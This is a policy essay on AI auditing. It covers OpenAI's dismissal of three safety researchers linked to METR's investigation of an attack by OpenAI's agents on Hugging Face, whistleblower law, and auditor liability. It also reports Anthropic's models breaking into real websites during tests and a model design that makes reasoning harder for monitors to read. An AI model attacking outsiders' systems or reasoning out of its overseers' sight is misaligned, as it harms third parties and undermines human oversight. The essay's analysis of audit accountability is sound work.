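A scientist who expects to lose their job for dissenting will probably stay quiet, however good the dissent procedure is. Auditors also need scientists to talk to them, because records rarely show everything that went wrong. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had helped investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information, but the researchers say this was a pretext for firing them.

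### What the three researchers worked on

In a 2025 paper they led before joining OpenAI, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni argued that companies should preserve people's ability to read a model's chain of thought, the notes it writes while working through a problem. Jasmine Wang was a co-author, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which reprints a Wall Street Journal report.

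OpenAI's newest flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor in this way. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* explains that the model passes information through some of its layers more than once before it writes anything, so it can do more reasoning that nobody can read. OpenAI acknowledged in its documentation that monitorability had decreased substantially. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied to critics that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The design is hard to discuss with an auditor because rivals would like to copy it.

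Over the summer Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid more opaque designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal OpenAI channel, and by August he and several colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he gave Greenblatt a copy, without company secrets, after OpenAI authorised him to discuss it.

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He says he warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access. Mia Glaese, a vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property. In a September letter citing The New York Times, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote that OpenAI had dictated the terms and provided data on only one week of the agents' operation. METR contracted Greenblatt to help read the logs, and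 Korbak wrote to him on OpenAI's internal messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted app.

Wang had campaigned for slower AI development. The three researchers credit her with coining the word "pacing", which more than a thousand AI company employees used in an open letter in July, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

### The leak investigation and the dismissals

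On 1 September the news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak within weeks. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. A week later OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. The dismissals were public by 1 October, when Common Dreams published *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026).

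Each researcher describes a different reason:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR. He says OpenAI gave no details and put nothing in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job".
- Balesni says OpenAI told him that he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.
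- Wang says the only reason she heard was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and ignored her request to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she says, she told the executive within minutes.

On 8 October they published a letter to OpenAI's board and three of its oversight and advisory groups, including the Safety and Security Committee. Financial Express reports that they denied leaking to The Information or dealing with outsiders beyond the scope of their jobs. They wrote that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was writing its internal policies as the work went on. They said that Korbak believed he was following those policies, and that Balesni had checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

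The letter urged OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, keep its models monitorable and support open discussion with outside researchers. The three also asked for clear rules on working with external safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are" (quoted by thezvi).

OpenAI replied the next day in a statement that The Indian Express (2026) printed in full. It said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and "a significant breach of trust beyond what’s outlined in the letter". It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. OpenAI has not published what it thinks they disclosed,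 and says it generally keeps employment matters private.

Twenty House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman on 29 October to ask what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They set a deadline of 13 November (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). News coverage up to early December does not appear to mention a reply, a lawsuit by any of the three, or an independent finding about the dismissals. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, but the case concerns the attack and OpenAI's safety procedures, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026).

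### Agreed and disputed facts

| Subject | Apparently undisputed | In dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with outsiders | OpenAI assigned Korbak to work with METR | Whether he or Balesni went beyond what OpenAI had authorised |
| Confidential information | OpenAI was investigating a leak about Astra's design | Whether any of the three shared secrets. They deny it, and Greenblatt denies leaking to The Information |
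| Signal | Some chats had disappearing messages, and OpenAI had not approved the app | How much this mattered. Balesni and Korbak say OpenAI's leaders cited the disappearing messages; OpenAI says using Signal was not the only reason |
| The executive's email | Wang opened a sensitive message | Whether this was why OpenAI dismissed her. OpenAI says the access itself was not a problem |
| Motive | All three had raised safety concerns at work or in public | Whether those concerns played any part in the dismissals |

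Outsiders cannot test either account. Understanding AI points out that a company that had retaliated would have strong incentives not to admit it. Dismissed employees also have reasons to describe their conduct favourably, and may not know what evidence the company holds. OpenAI's 2024 dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks does not settle the matter. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that it was unclear what they had supposedly leaked. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him exactly which disclosure it fired him for, according to thezvi, but Korbak and Balesni say they still don't know which disclosure led to their own dismissals.

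### Telling a briefing from a leak

OpenAI assigned Korbak to explain its systems to METR and later decided whether he had done so properly. When one company does both, its staff cannot be sure in advance which answers it will treat as breaches.

Suppose METR asks an engineer why the agents' written reasoning is missing at a crucial point. An honest answer may require describing the model's architecture. If so, an engineer instructed both to help METR understand the attack and to keep the architecture secret can't do both. The company can decide months later which instruction mattered more, and outsiders can't check that decision because the disputed answer is confidential.

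Greenblatt was working for METR on the investigation while also arguing publicly against opaque designs, so a message to him could have been part of the audit, part of his campaign or both. The messages were deleted, which makes the dispute harder to resolve because they may have been the best evidence for whichever side is right. Korbak calls disappearing messages a "basic security best practice", and deleting them does limit what a thief could steal.

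OpenAI's November agreements with four outside groups partly clarify who may talk to assessors. If an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a copy of an NPR story. Pre-approved staff therefore know that they may talk, but other employees cannot raise a worry with the assessors in confidence. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, though an assessor has to know about someone before asking for them. Zvi reports that the three former researchers think the terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide things.

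### What fear costs an audit

Staff often know about a problem before any auditor does. The House Democrats' letter, citing The New York Times, says that months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time.

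If eight engineers know a monitoring system failed, and each has a 30% chance of telling the auditor, the auditor has a 94% chance of hearing about it (1 − 0.7⁸). If fear reduces each engineer's chance to 5%, the auditor's chance falls to 34%. When only two engineers know, the same fear reduces the auditor's chance from 51% to about 10%, so the drop is proportionally larger when fewer people know about a problem. These figures assume that the engineers decide independently. A public dismissal frightens all of them at once, which would make the real chance even lower.

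Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties. Wang also worries that employees will be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", as quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. This is second-hand evidence from people in a dispute with the company, and OpenAI says many of its researchers work productively with outside groups. An anonymous staff survey by the board's safety committee could show how common the fear is.

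### Whom the law protects

Most whistleblower laws list the people to whom an employee may report. Private auditors are rarely on the list.

| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report | To whom | Does a private auditor count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | The Attorney General, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate | No |
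| EU Whistleblower Directive, as applied to the AI Act | Employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act | An internal channel, the authorities and, under some conditions, the public | Only if the company makes the auditor part of its internal channel |
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Current and former employees and some contractors | A violation of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor or public body | No |
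| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (federal bill) | Employees and independent contractors | Security flaws that could allow theft of AI technology, violations of federal law, and failures to respond to serious dangers | Federal agencies, Congress, a supervisor, or someone working for the employer who can investigate | The bill does not name auditors, so a court would have to decide |

SB 53 could still help someone in Korbak's position. If his job made him a covered employee, the law might protect his warnings to managers about monitorability, provided he had reasonable cause to believe they revealed a danger the law covers. It would not protect his messages to METR. He would have to show that his warnings to managers contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed him anyway for legitimate reasons.

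The EU whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. If a worker reports a breach and then suffers harm at work, the employer has to prove that it had good reasons for its actions. A company may let a third party run its internal reporting channel, and the directive's preamble mentions auditors as an option. A developer could therefore bring conversations with its auditor under the directive by having the auditor run that channel. But the protection works through national laws, so an engineer in San Francisco with an American contract may struggle to use it.

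New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has no whistleblower section, so staff in New York depend on the state's general labour law. The federal bill, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January. Under the bill, an employee may report to someone "working for the employer" with the power to investigate. A lawyer could argue that this includes an auditor the company hired. The argument would be weaker for METR, which takes no payment from the companies it evaluates.

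Federal trade-secret law has a similar gap. It protects someone who reveals a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, but it does not mention auditors. A scientist who tells an auditor about a serious danger should therefore also report it in writing to a manager or the Attorney General, because the law is more likely to protect that report.

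In November, California's expert panel recommended extending the state's AI whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees, CalMatters reported. This would help embedded staff from outside firms, and people who fear a lawsuit or the loss of their shares after they leave. It would not have changed the position of Korbak, Balesni and Wang, who were employees when OpenAI dismissed them. As CalMatters describes it, the proposal would protect more people but not expand the list of people they may talk to. Legislators could add to that list any auditor that the state has licensed or the company has appointed.

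Even that would leave out most of what an auditor needs to hear. An engineer who answers a routine question about how often a monitor fails is not reporting a crime or a catastrophe. The law should protect truthful answers to an auditor's questions whether or not they reveal wrongdoing.

### Rules against pressuring financial auditors

Financial regulation protects audits from interference by the company being audited. A rule that the SEC adopted in 2003 to carry out the Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars directors and officers of listed companies from misleading their auditor about anything material. It also bars them, and anyone acting under their direction, from coercing, manipulating or fraudulently influencing the auditor if they know, or should know, that this could make the company's accounts materially misleading. The SEC's examples of possible violations include offering the auditor future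 employment, threatening to cancel the audit, and trying to have an audit partner removed for objecting to the company's accounting.

No comparable rule protects METR or Apollo. A version for AI could forbid a company from threatening to cut off an evaluator's access over a draft finding, or from giving the evaluator test logs that managers know are incomplete. It should still let the company argue with the evaluator and openly withhold agreed categories of information.

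Copying the financial rule would leave employees unprotected, because it protects the auditor from pressure but gives no job security to a bookkeeper who answers the auditor's questions. Only the SEC can bring a civil case under the rule. It would also be hard to apply to the OpenAI dismissals, even if the researchers' account is correct, because METR had published its report about a month earlier. The dismissals could not have changed that report's verdict, although they could affect what staff tell the next auditor.

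British company law covers employees more directly. A financial auditor can require any officer or employee to provide information needed for the audit, and anyone who knowingly or recklessly gives a misleading answer commits an offence. An employee with a legal duty to answer does not have to guess whether the company permits it. For AI audits, legislators could add a short list of exceptions for secrets that only specially cleared auditors may hear.

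### The company's case

A company has to be able to investigate leaks. The Information had published a story about the design of OpenAI's most important model, and the right details could save a rival months of work. Investigators can reasonably ask about self-deleting encrypted chats on personal phones, even when the chats turn out to be harmless.

Retaliation claims are also hard for a company to answer in public. If OpenAI described exactly what someone had leaked, it would repeat the leak and might be sued over privacy or defamation. The public therefore hears mostly from the people OpenAI dismissed. OpenAI's silence is consistent with either retaliation or a serious breach that it cannot describe.

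Unlimited protection would invite abuse. An employee who expects to lose their job could send METR a safety complaint just to gain protection, and a thief could copy files and claim to be briefing an auditor. The law should protect conversations with an auditor who has agreed to keep secrets, and documents sent through a secure channel. It should not protect someone who takes model weights home or gives trade secrets to a reporter when an auditor or regulator was ready to listen.

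These are good reasons not to explain a dismissal to the newspapers, but they don't justify refusing to explain it to the employee. The three researchers say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. A company can tell an employee which disclosure broke which rule without revealing anything the employee doesn't already know.

### Protections to agree before an audit

The company and the auditor can provide most of the missing protection by contract. The most useful document is a short written authorization for each employee the company expects to deal with the auditor. It should name the auditor's staff, list the few subjects that are off limits, and specify which messaging tools to use and how long to keep the messages. It should also name someone who will answer questions about borderline cases within one working day. The company may add restrictions later,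 but only in writing and only for future conversations. The company should not dismiss an employee for a good-faith mistake within these limits.

Employees who are not on that list should still be able to approach the auditor. A notice to all staff could say that they may report any safety concern to the auditor privately. The notice would not name the subjects that only the designated contacts may discuss in detail. This arrangement works only if the audit contract guarantees private interviews.

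A log of what employees shared would help resolve disputes, but it could expose confidential sources, so the auditor should keep it sealed. Each entry would record the date, the employee, the subject and any documents exchanged. The company would receive only a monthly list of subjects, and a neutral reviewer could open the relevant entries if a dispute arose. If Korbak and METR had kept such a log, someone could now compare it with OpenAI's allegations.

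That reviewer should examine the case before the company dismisses anyone over contact with an auditor, or soon after they dissented:

1. The company may cut off the employee's access to its systems immediately, but it continues to pay their salary, and their shares continue to vest.
2. Within two working days, the company tells the employee and the reviewer in writing which disclosure it objects to and which rule it broke.
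3. The reviewer, whom the supervisory body appoints, reads the evidence and hears both sides. If the company needs to search a personal phone, the reviewer looks for the specified messages and passes on only those.
4. Within 15 working days, the reviewer decides whether the written authority covered the disclosure, whether any breach was an honest mistake, and whether the company would have dismissed someone who did the same thing but had never criticised it.
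5. The company makes the final decision. If it dismisses the employee against the reviewer's advice, it gives its reasons to the board and the regulator. If the employee agrees, the reviewer publishes a short conclusion without the secrets.

A reviewer in the OpenAI case could have checked whether Balesni's proposal contained company secrets and whether Wang had asked the IT department to remove her access. Neither check would have required OpenAI to publish anything confidential. The reviewer might have found a serious breach, which would have given OpenAI's account some independent support.

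If there is no supervisory body, the board's independent committee would have to appoint the reviewer, and employees might reasonably doubt that person's independence. The employee should therefore be able to reject one candidate and should keep the right to go to court whatever the reviewer decides.

Exit agreements should not punish people for talking after they leave. Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned from OpenAI in 2024, said he gave up equity so that he could criticise the company, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. OpenAI later said it would stop using the clauses that required this and would not take back vested shares. A company should promise in every employment and exit agreement that it will not cancel shares, reclaim severance pay or sue because a former employee confidentially gave truthful safety information to an auditor or regulator. The promise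 should also cover contractors and the auditor's own staff.

Employees asked for something similar before embedded auditors existed. In June 2024, more than a dozen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (reported in Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). They wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. A licensed auditor could be that organisation if employees can contact it without asking the company first.

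## Holding auditors responsible for bad audits

A good audit can still reach a wrong verdict, so the remedy should depend on what the auditor did. If a careful auditor clears 50 models and each clearance has a 2% chance of being wrong, there is a 64% chance that at least one is wrong (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). A rule that punished every wrong verdict would therefore eventually punish most careful auditors.

| What happened | Example | Remedy |
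|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | The auditor ran the accepted tests properly, but they could not reveal a dangerous ability | A prompt public correction and better tests |
| Negligence | The auditor never checked whether the logs were complete | Retraining for a minor first lapse; a fine, damages and suspension for a serious or repeated one |
| Dishonesty | The auditor reports a test that it never ran | Loss of licence, damages and, if there is good evidence of intent, prosecution |
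| Harm caused by testing | A model breaks into a stranger's server during a test | Immediate notice to the victim, repairs and compensation, whatever the verdict |

To tell negligence from an honest mistake, the supervisory body should ask what a competent auditor would have done with the same access, time and evidence. The best evidence is the audit file and any plan the auditor registered in advance, because they were written without hindsight. An auditor who later discovers a mistake should correct the verdict within days, because keeping quiet about even an honest mistake would be dishonest.

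### To whom an auditor owes a duty of care

Victims who sue an auditor for negligence must show that it owed them a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm them. American courts have mostly kept this duty narrow for financial audits.

The best-known limit on auditors' liability comes from the New York Court of Appeals' *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* (1931). The accounting firm Touche, Niven had certified that a rubber importer was worth about $1.07 million when it was insolvent. One of the importer's employees had added $706,843 of invented sales to the ledger. A jury could find that the auditors never checked the 17 invoices behind that figure, which had no shipping numbers. Touche supplied 32 certified copies of the balance sheet, and Ultramares lent the importer money after seeing one. After the importer went bankrupt, a jury awarded Ultramares $187,576.

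The judges accepted that the audit was negligent but decided Touche owed the lender no duty to avoid negligence. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared that such a duty could make accountants liable for a careless slip "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Touche still owed lenders a duty not to commit fraud, and claiming to know something it had not checked would count as fraud. Cardozo thought extreme negligence could too, and the court ordered a new trial on the fraud claim, according to EBSCO's *Ultramares Case Establishes Liability for Auditors*.

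California's rule comes from the California Supreme Court's *Bily v. Arthur Young & Co* (1992). Arthur Young had approved accounts showing that Osborne Computer, an early maker of portable computers, made a profit of $69,000 in 1982. Investors who lost their money hired an expert, who found more than 40 deficiencies in the audit and calculated that Osborne had really lost over $3 million. A senior auditor on the team had identified $1.3 million in unrecorded liabilities and recommended warning the board about weak controls, but his superiors did not do so. A jury awarded the investors about $4.3 million for negligence. The Supreme Court reversed the award and set out who can sue:

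- The client can sue for ordinary negligence.
- An outsider can sue over a negligent false statement if the auditor intended the report to influence that person, or a limited group, in a particular kind of transaction.
- Anyone who could foreseeably rely on the report can sue for intentional fraud.

The majority reasoned that the client controls the accounts, so an auditor's liability could be far out of proportion to its fault. Investors can also protect themselves by commissioning their own audit or demanding better terms, unlike what the court called the "presumptively powerless consumer". Finally, auditors might respond to wider liability by avoiding young industries, where many clients fail, without improving their work for other clients.

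### What this means for people harmed by an AI system

To hold an auditor liable for negligently clearing a model, a business that bought the model and lost money would probably have to show that the auditor intended its verdict to influence purchases like that one. This would be easier if the auditor wrote the report for that buyer. California's AB 1405 requires an auditor to give its report to the audited company but doesn't specify who else may see it. If the report was written only for that company, outsiders would struggle to show that the auditor meant to influence them.

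An injured patient may have a better case. Cardozo contrasted careless words with dangerous products, whose makers could already be liable to strangers for physical injuries. A Massachusetts opinion in *B. Economic Harm*, part of a Harvard law casebook, similarly separates a professional's duty to avoid causing personal injuries from the duty to avoid causing financial losses. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, which had given the shoes its seal of approval.

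She had relied on the seal, however, while the patient has probably never heard of the auditor. A court could also decide that the auditor's mistake was too remote from the injury, because the auditor neither released the model nor attacked the hospital. But the patient could not have commissioned an audit or negotiated with the developer, so one of the main reasons for limiting liability in *Bily* does not apply.

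A regulator may be able to sue on behalf of victims. In *Arthur Andersen v. Superior Court (Quackenbush)* (1998), the California Court of Appeal let the state's insurance commissioner, who was liquidating an insolvent insurer, sue the insurer's auditor for the benefit of the policyholders, as Maroney, Pacini and Hillison explain in *Auditor negligent misrepresentation*. They warn that the case may be an exception.

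Legislators could remove much of this uncertainty by making AI auditors owe a duty of care to anyone who might foreseeably suffer physical injury or property damage, and by letting a regulator sue on their behalf. Claims for purely financial losses could stay limited to people the auditor knew would rely on the verdict.

### The certifier of the PIP breast implants

TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, approved the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. PIP filled many of its implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. By the time French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had PIP implants.

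TÜV had to check PIP's design documents and quality system. It made eight visits between 1998 and 2008 and announced all of them in advance, so PIP's staff could hide the industrial silicone and falsify records before the inspectors arrived. TÜV did not inspect business records or have the implants tested. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who sought €40,000 from TÜV, argued that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have shown that the company was not using the approved gel.

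In 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. But once a certifier had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court said that the certifier's role was to protect patients, but that national law determined when a negligent certifier must compensate them. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then rejected Schmitt's claim.

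French courts disagreed about whether TÜV was liable. A court in Toulon ruled against TÜV in 2013, and an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed this in 2015. France's highest civil court overturned the reversal in 2018, and in 2021 an appeal court in Paris found that TÜV had been negligent. PIP's founder received a four-year prison sentence for fraud, but his company was bankrupt, so TÜV was a much more promising source of compensation.

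A developer's deception should not automatically excuse its auditor. The law or the audit contract should list warning signs that require deeper checks, such as missing logs, contradictory records or a tip from an employee. Auditors should also run some checks when there are no warning signs, because a skilled deceiver may leave none. The EU's newer rules on medical devices require certifiers to visit unannounced at least once every five years. AI models change much faster than medical devices, so an auditor should demand raw records without notice at least once a year.

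### Sanctions that are too large or too small

Scholl notes that Arthur Andersen's clients abandoned it after Enron collapsed. In June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents. The fine was only $500,000, but the conviction ended Andersen's work for listed companies, and the firm, which had employed about 85,000 people, largely shut down. In 2005, too late to save the firm, the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the jury instructions had not properly required proof that Andersen's staff knew they were doing wrong.

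Andersen's collapse left four large accounting firms, and Scholl argues that governments have since deliberately avoided putting another out of business. In 2005 KPMG admitted selling fraudulent tax shelters, but prosecutors agreed to defer prosecution in return for $456 million and outside monitoring. A supervisor of AI auditors would be even more reluctant to close one, because there are so few.

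The fine on FTX's auditor had the opposite problem. Prager Metis had issued two audit reports on the cryptocurrency exchange, which collapsed owing customers roughly $8 billion more than it had. The Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that the firm had not understood the risk in FTX's relationship with a trading company under the same owner. In 2024 Prager Metis settled without admitting or denying the allegations. It paid the $745,000 that Scholl criticises, hired an outside consultant and accepted limits on new clients. In the earlier example, an honest verdict cost an auditor $600,000 in expected income. A fine of $745,000 would outweigh that loss only if the supervisor caught more than 81% of bad audits.

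A supervisor needs penalties that punish an auditor without closing it. The supervisor could make a negligent auditor repay its fee, charge a fine of several times the fee for a serious failure, and bar the people responsible from leading audits. If the whole organisation must lose its licence, the supervisor could let its innocent staff finish their work under another auditor. This would preserve most of their expertise and make the threat of closure more credible.

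### What California's new laws do

Under AB 1405, the state can remove an auditor from its register and refer it to the Attorney General, but the law sets no fines. An auditor removed from the register could still do any work that falls outside the law's definition of an audit.

The law does make dishonesty easier to prove. According to CalMatters, each report must include a signed and dated statement that the audit followed the law's requirements. An auditor who signs without checking claims knowledge it does not have, which is close to what Cardozo considered fraud. Under the law, auditors also may not stop their employees from reporting suspected violations to the Attorney General, the Labor Commissioner or the state's misconduct website, or retaliate against those who do.

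SB 813 lets the state suspend or end an auditor's designation as an independent verification organization, but again sets no fine. Under the bill, failing to meet one of its standards does not by itself create liability, so a victim would still have to win under another law, such as negligence law.

Brundage and colleagues want the body that oversees auditors to be able to fine them. California could amend AB 1405 to add fines linked to the audit fee. An auditor's right to fix a problem before being removed should not apply to deliberate fraud, because an auditor who invented a test result cannot fix that by running the test after someone complains.

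### Should an audit help a developer in court?

The law firm Pillsbury called an early draft of California's SB 813 a "certification shield", because it gave a developer a defence against certain lawsuits if an approved organisation had certified its model. Under the next version, such a developer was only presumed to have taken reasonable care, so a victim could still win by proving it had not. In the final law, according to CalMatters, an audit done to one of the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

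Mondaq suggests that courts may count the audit in the developer's favour, but says the clause's exact meaning is unclear. The clause applies whatever the audit found, so it could also help victims. If an auditor warned that a model could attack hospitals and the developer released it anyway, the warning would be strong evidence against the developer.

Supporters of a legal benefit can point out that California does not require audits, so developers need a reason to volunteer. Without one, a strict audit carries a legal risk because it creates a written record of faults that victims can use, which a developer who never looks for problems would not have. Rewarding audits would offset this risk and give cautious developers some certainty about their legal position.

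The argument against shielding audited developers from liability is that they would buy audits for the protection and choose whichever auditor gave them the least trouble. Victims would then lose compensation because of an audit they had no part in arranging. Brundage and colleagues warn that a broad shield in return for shallow audits would leave almost everyone worse off. They find the case for a shield strongest when a user deliberately misuses a model in a way that even best practice could not plausibly have prevented.

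It would be better for an audit to reduce punishment but not compensation. If a court would otherwise order a developer to pay $10 million in compensation and $20 million in punitive damages, a strict audit could spare it the $20 million, and the victims would still get their $10 million. The developer should qualify for the reduction only if it did not choose the auditor, disclosed everything the auditor asked for and fixed the problems the auditor found, and if the audit covered the kind of harm that occurred.

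### Who is responsible for harm during tests

Anthropic's models broke into real websites during tests that the company ran with Irregular, an outside contractor. The owners of those websites had not agreed to take part in any test.

Responsibility should follow control:

| Task | Who should be responsible |
|---|---|
| Warning the evaluator what the model can do and which safeguards are off | Developer |
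| Isolating the test from the internet | Whoever runs the test environment |
| Confirming the isolation before the first run | Both, separately |
| Watching the test and stopping it | Whoever the contract names, with the other able to stop it too |
| Telling victims and the authorities | Whoever discovers the harm first, without waiting for the other |

Unexpected behaviour by a model should not excuse the contractor, since isolation exists to contain it. The developer should also remain responsible after hiring a contractor, because the developer knows the model better and can refuse to start the test. If neither looked at what the models were doing, both failed to notice the problem in time. Prosecution would usually be wrong unless someone knowingly let a model attack outsiders or hid the attack afterwards.

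Victims cannot tell who made the mistake, so the developer should compensate them first and then recover the contractor's share. Suppose a break-in causes $4 million of damage, and a court holds the contractor 60% responsible and the developer 40%. If each pays only its own share and the contractor has just $1 million, the victims get $2.6 million. If the developer has to pay first, they get the full $4 million, and the developer recovers $1 million from the contractor. This gives developers a reason to hire contractors who are careful and properly insured.

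A contractor involved in such an incident should not audit the developer's response, because it would be judging its own work. AB 1405 already forbids this for covered audits.

### What stronger liability would cost

The NTIA, a US agency that advises on technology policy, collected arguments for and against auditor liability. The nonprofit ForHumanity wanted AI auditors to be liable for "false assurance of compliance", while researchers cited by the agency warned that fear of legal repercussions can weaken an audit. Brundage and colleagues add that auditors, who usually have much less money than developers, may refuse to examine the riskiest systems, where outside checks matter most.

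Suppose a careful auditor has a 0.2% chance of being wrongly held liable for a $1 billion catastrophe. Its expected liability is $2 million, twice its $1 million fee, so it would be sensible to decline the audit. Even if it accepted, victims might gain little, because an auditor with $5 million could pay for only 0.5% of the harm.

A cap on damages would help, provided that courts can tell good audits from bad. Suppose the cap is $10 million and cutting corners saves an auditor $300,000. If a careless auditor has a 5% chance of having to pay the full $10 million and a careful one has a 0.2% chance, their expected damages are $500,000 and $20,000, so carelessness costs more than it saves. But if courts wrongly held careful auditors liable 3% of the time, a careful auditor's expected damages would be $300,000. Carelessness would then add only $200,000 in expected damages, less than the $300,000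 it saves. The California Supreme Court quoted a legal economist who made the same point, that liability deters carelessness only to the extent that good work reduces liability. Specialists should therefore advise the court on whether the auditor was negligent.

Fear of lawsuits can also make verdicts useless. An auditor might write that "nothing came to our attention" instead of estimating the risk, or warn about every model because people rarely sue over an unnecessary warning. Supervisors should treat an evasive verdict as a deficiency and count false alarms as well as missed dangers.

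### Insurance, signatures and track records

Compulsory insurance would ensure that victims can be paid up to the cap. The EU's AI Act already requires the notified bodies that check certain high-risk systems to carry liability insurance, unless the state accepts the liability. An insurer can also charge careless auditors more or refuse to cover them. But insurance weakens deterrence if the insurer pays for every mistake, so the auditor should pay the first part of each loss, and the policy should exclude deliberate fraud. Cover may be hard to find, since Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers are starting to exclude harm from AI.

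The person who leads an audit should sign it by name. American accounting firms have had to disclose the partner in charge of each listed company's audit since 2017. A named signatory cannot leave a bad record behind by moving to another firm. But a firm could make a junior employee sign, so the signatory must have the authority to refuse. If someone more senior overrules the team, as happened at Arthur Young, that person should sign too. The supervisor could keep a signatory's name confidential when there is a real threat to their safety.

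Published track records would discourage both overconfidence and needless alarm. Auditors could give probabilities for events that someone can later check, such as whether an independent team will break a safeguard within 100 hours. One way to score these forecasts is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better.

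If the true chance is 10%, an auditor who forecasts 10% gets an average score of 0.09 (0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01). One who exaggerates the chance to 40% gets 0.18 (0.1 × 0.36 + 0.9 × 0.16), which is twice as bad. The record should cover many forecasts, because one could be right by luck, and the supervisor should choose the questions so that auditors cannot pick easy ones. The record should also leave out forecasts that no longer apply because the developer fixed the problem after a warning. Catastrophes will hopefully be too rare to score, so a good record on smaller questions is only indirect evidence that an auditor can judge the largest risks.

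### Safe harbours for good-faith work

A safe harbour protects people from certain legal claims if they meet its conditions. An auditor may need one because a developer could sue if its share price falls after an unfavourable audit, and even a weak case could bankrupt a small nonprofit. Brundage and colleagues would also protect good-faith testers from losing their accounts. Developers can promise both protections in a contract without waiting for legislation.

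To qualify for the protection, an auditor should have followed the agreed testing rules, kept secrets secure, disclosed conflicts of interest and promptly corrected known mistakes. It should have to show its records if someone disputes this. The protection should not cover fraud, gross negligence or tests on systems whose owners had not given permission.

Brundage and colleagues also want to avoid a gap in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for harm within the audit's scope. A safe harbour could therefore stop a developer from suing the auditor over an honest verdict without taking away an injured outsider's right to compensation. If legislators also protect the auditor from the outsider's claim, the developer should have to pay that claim in full.
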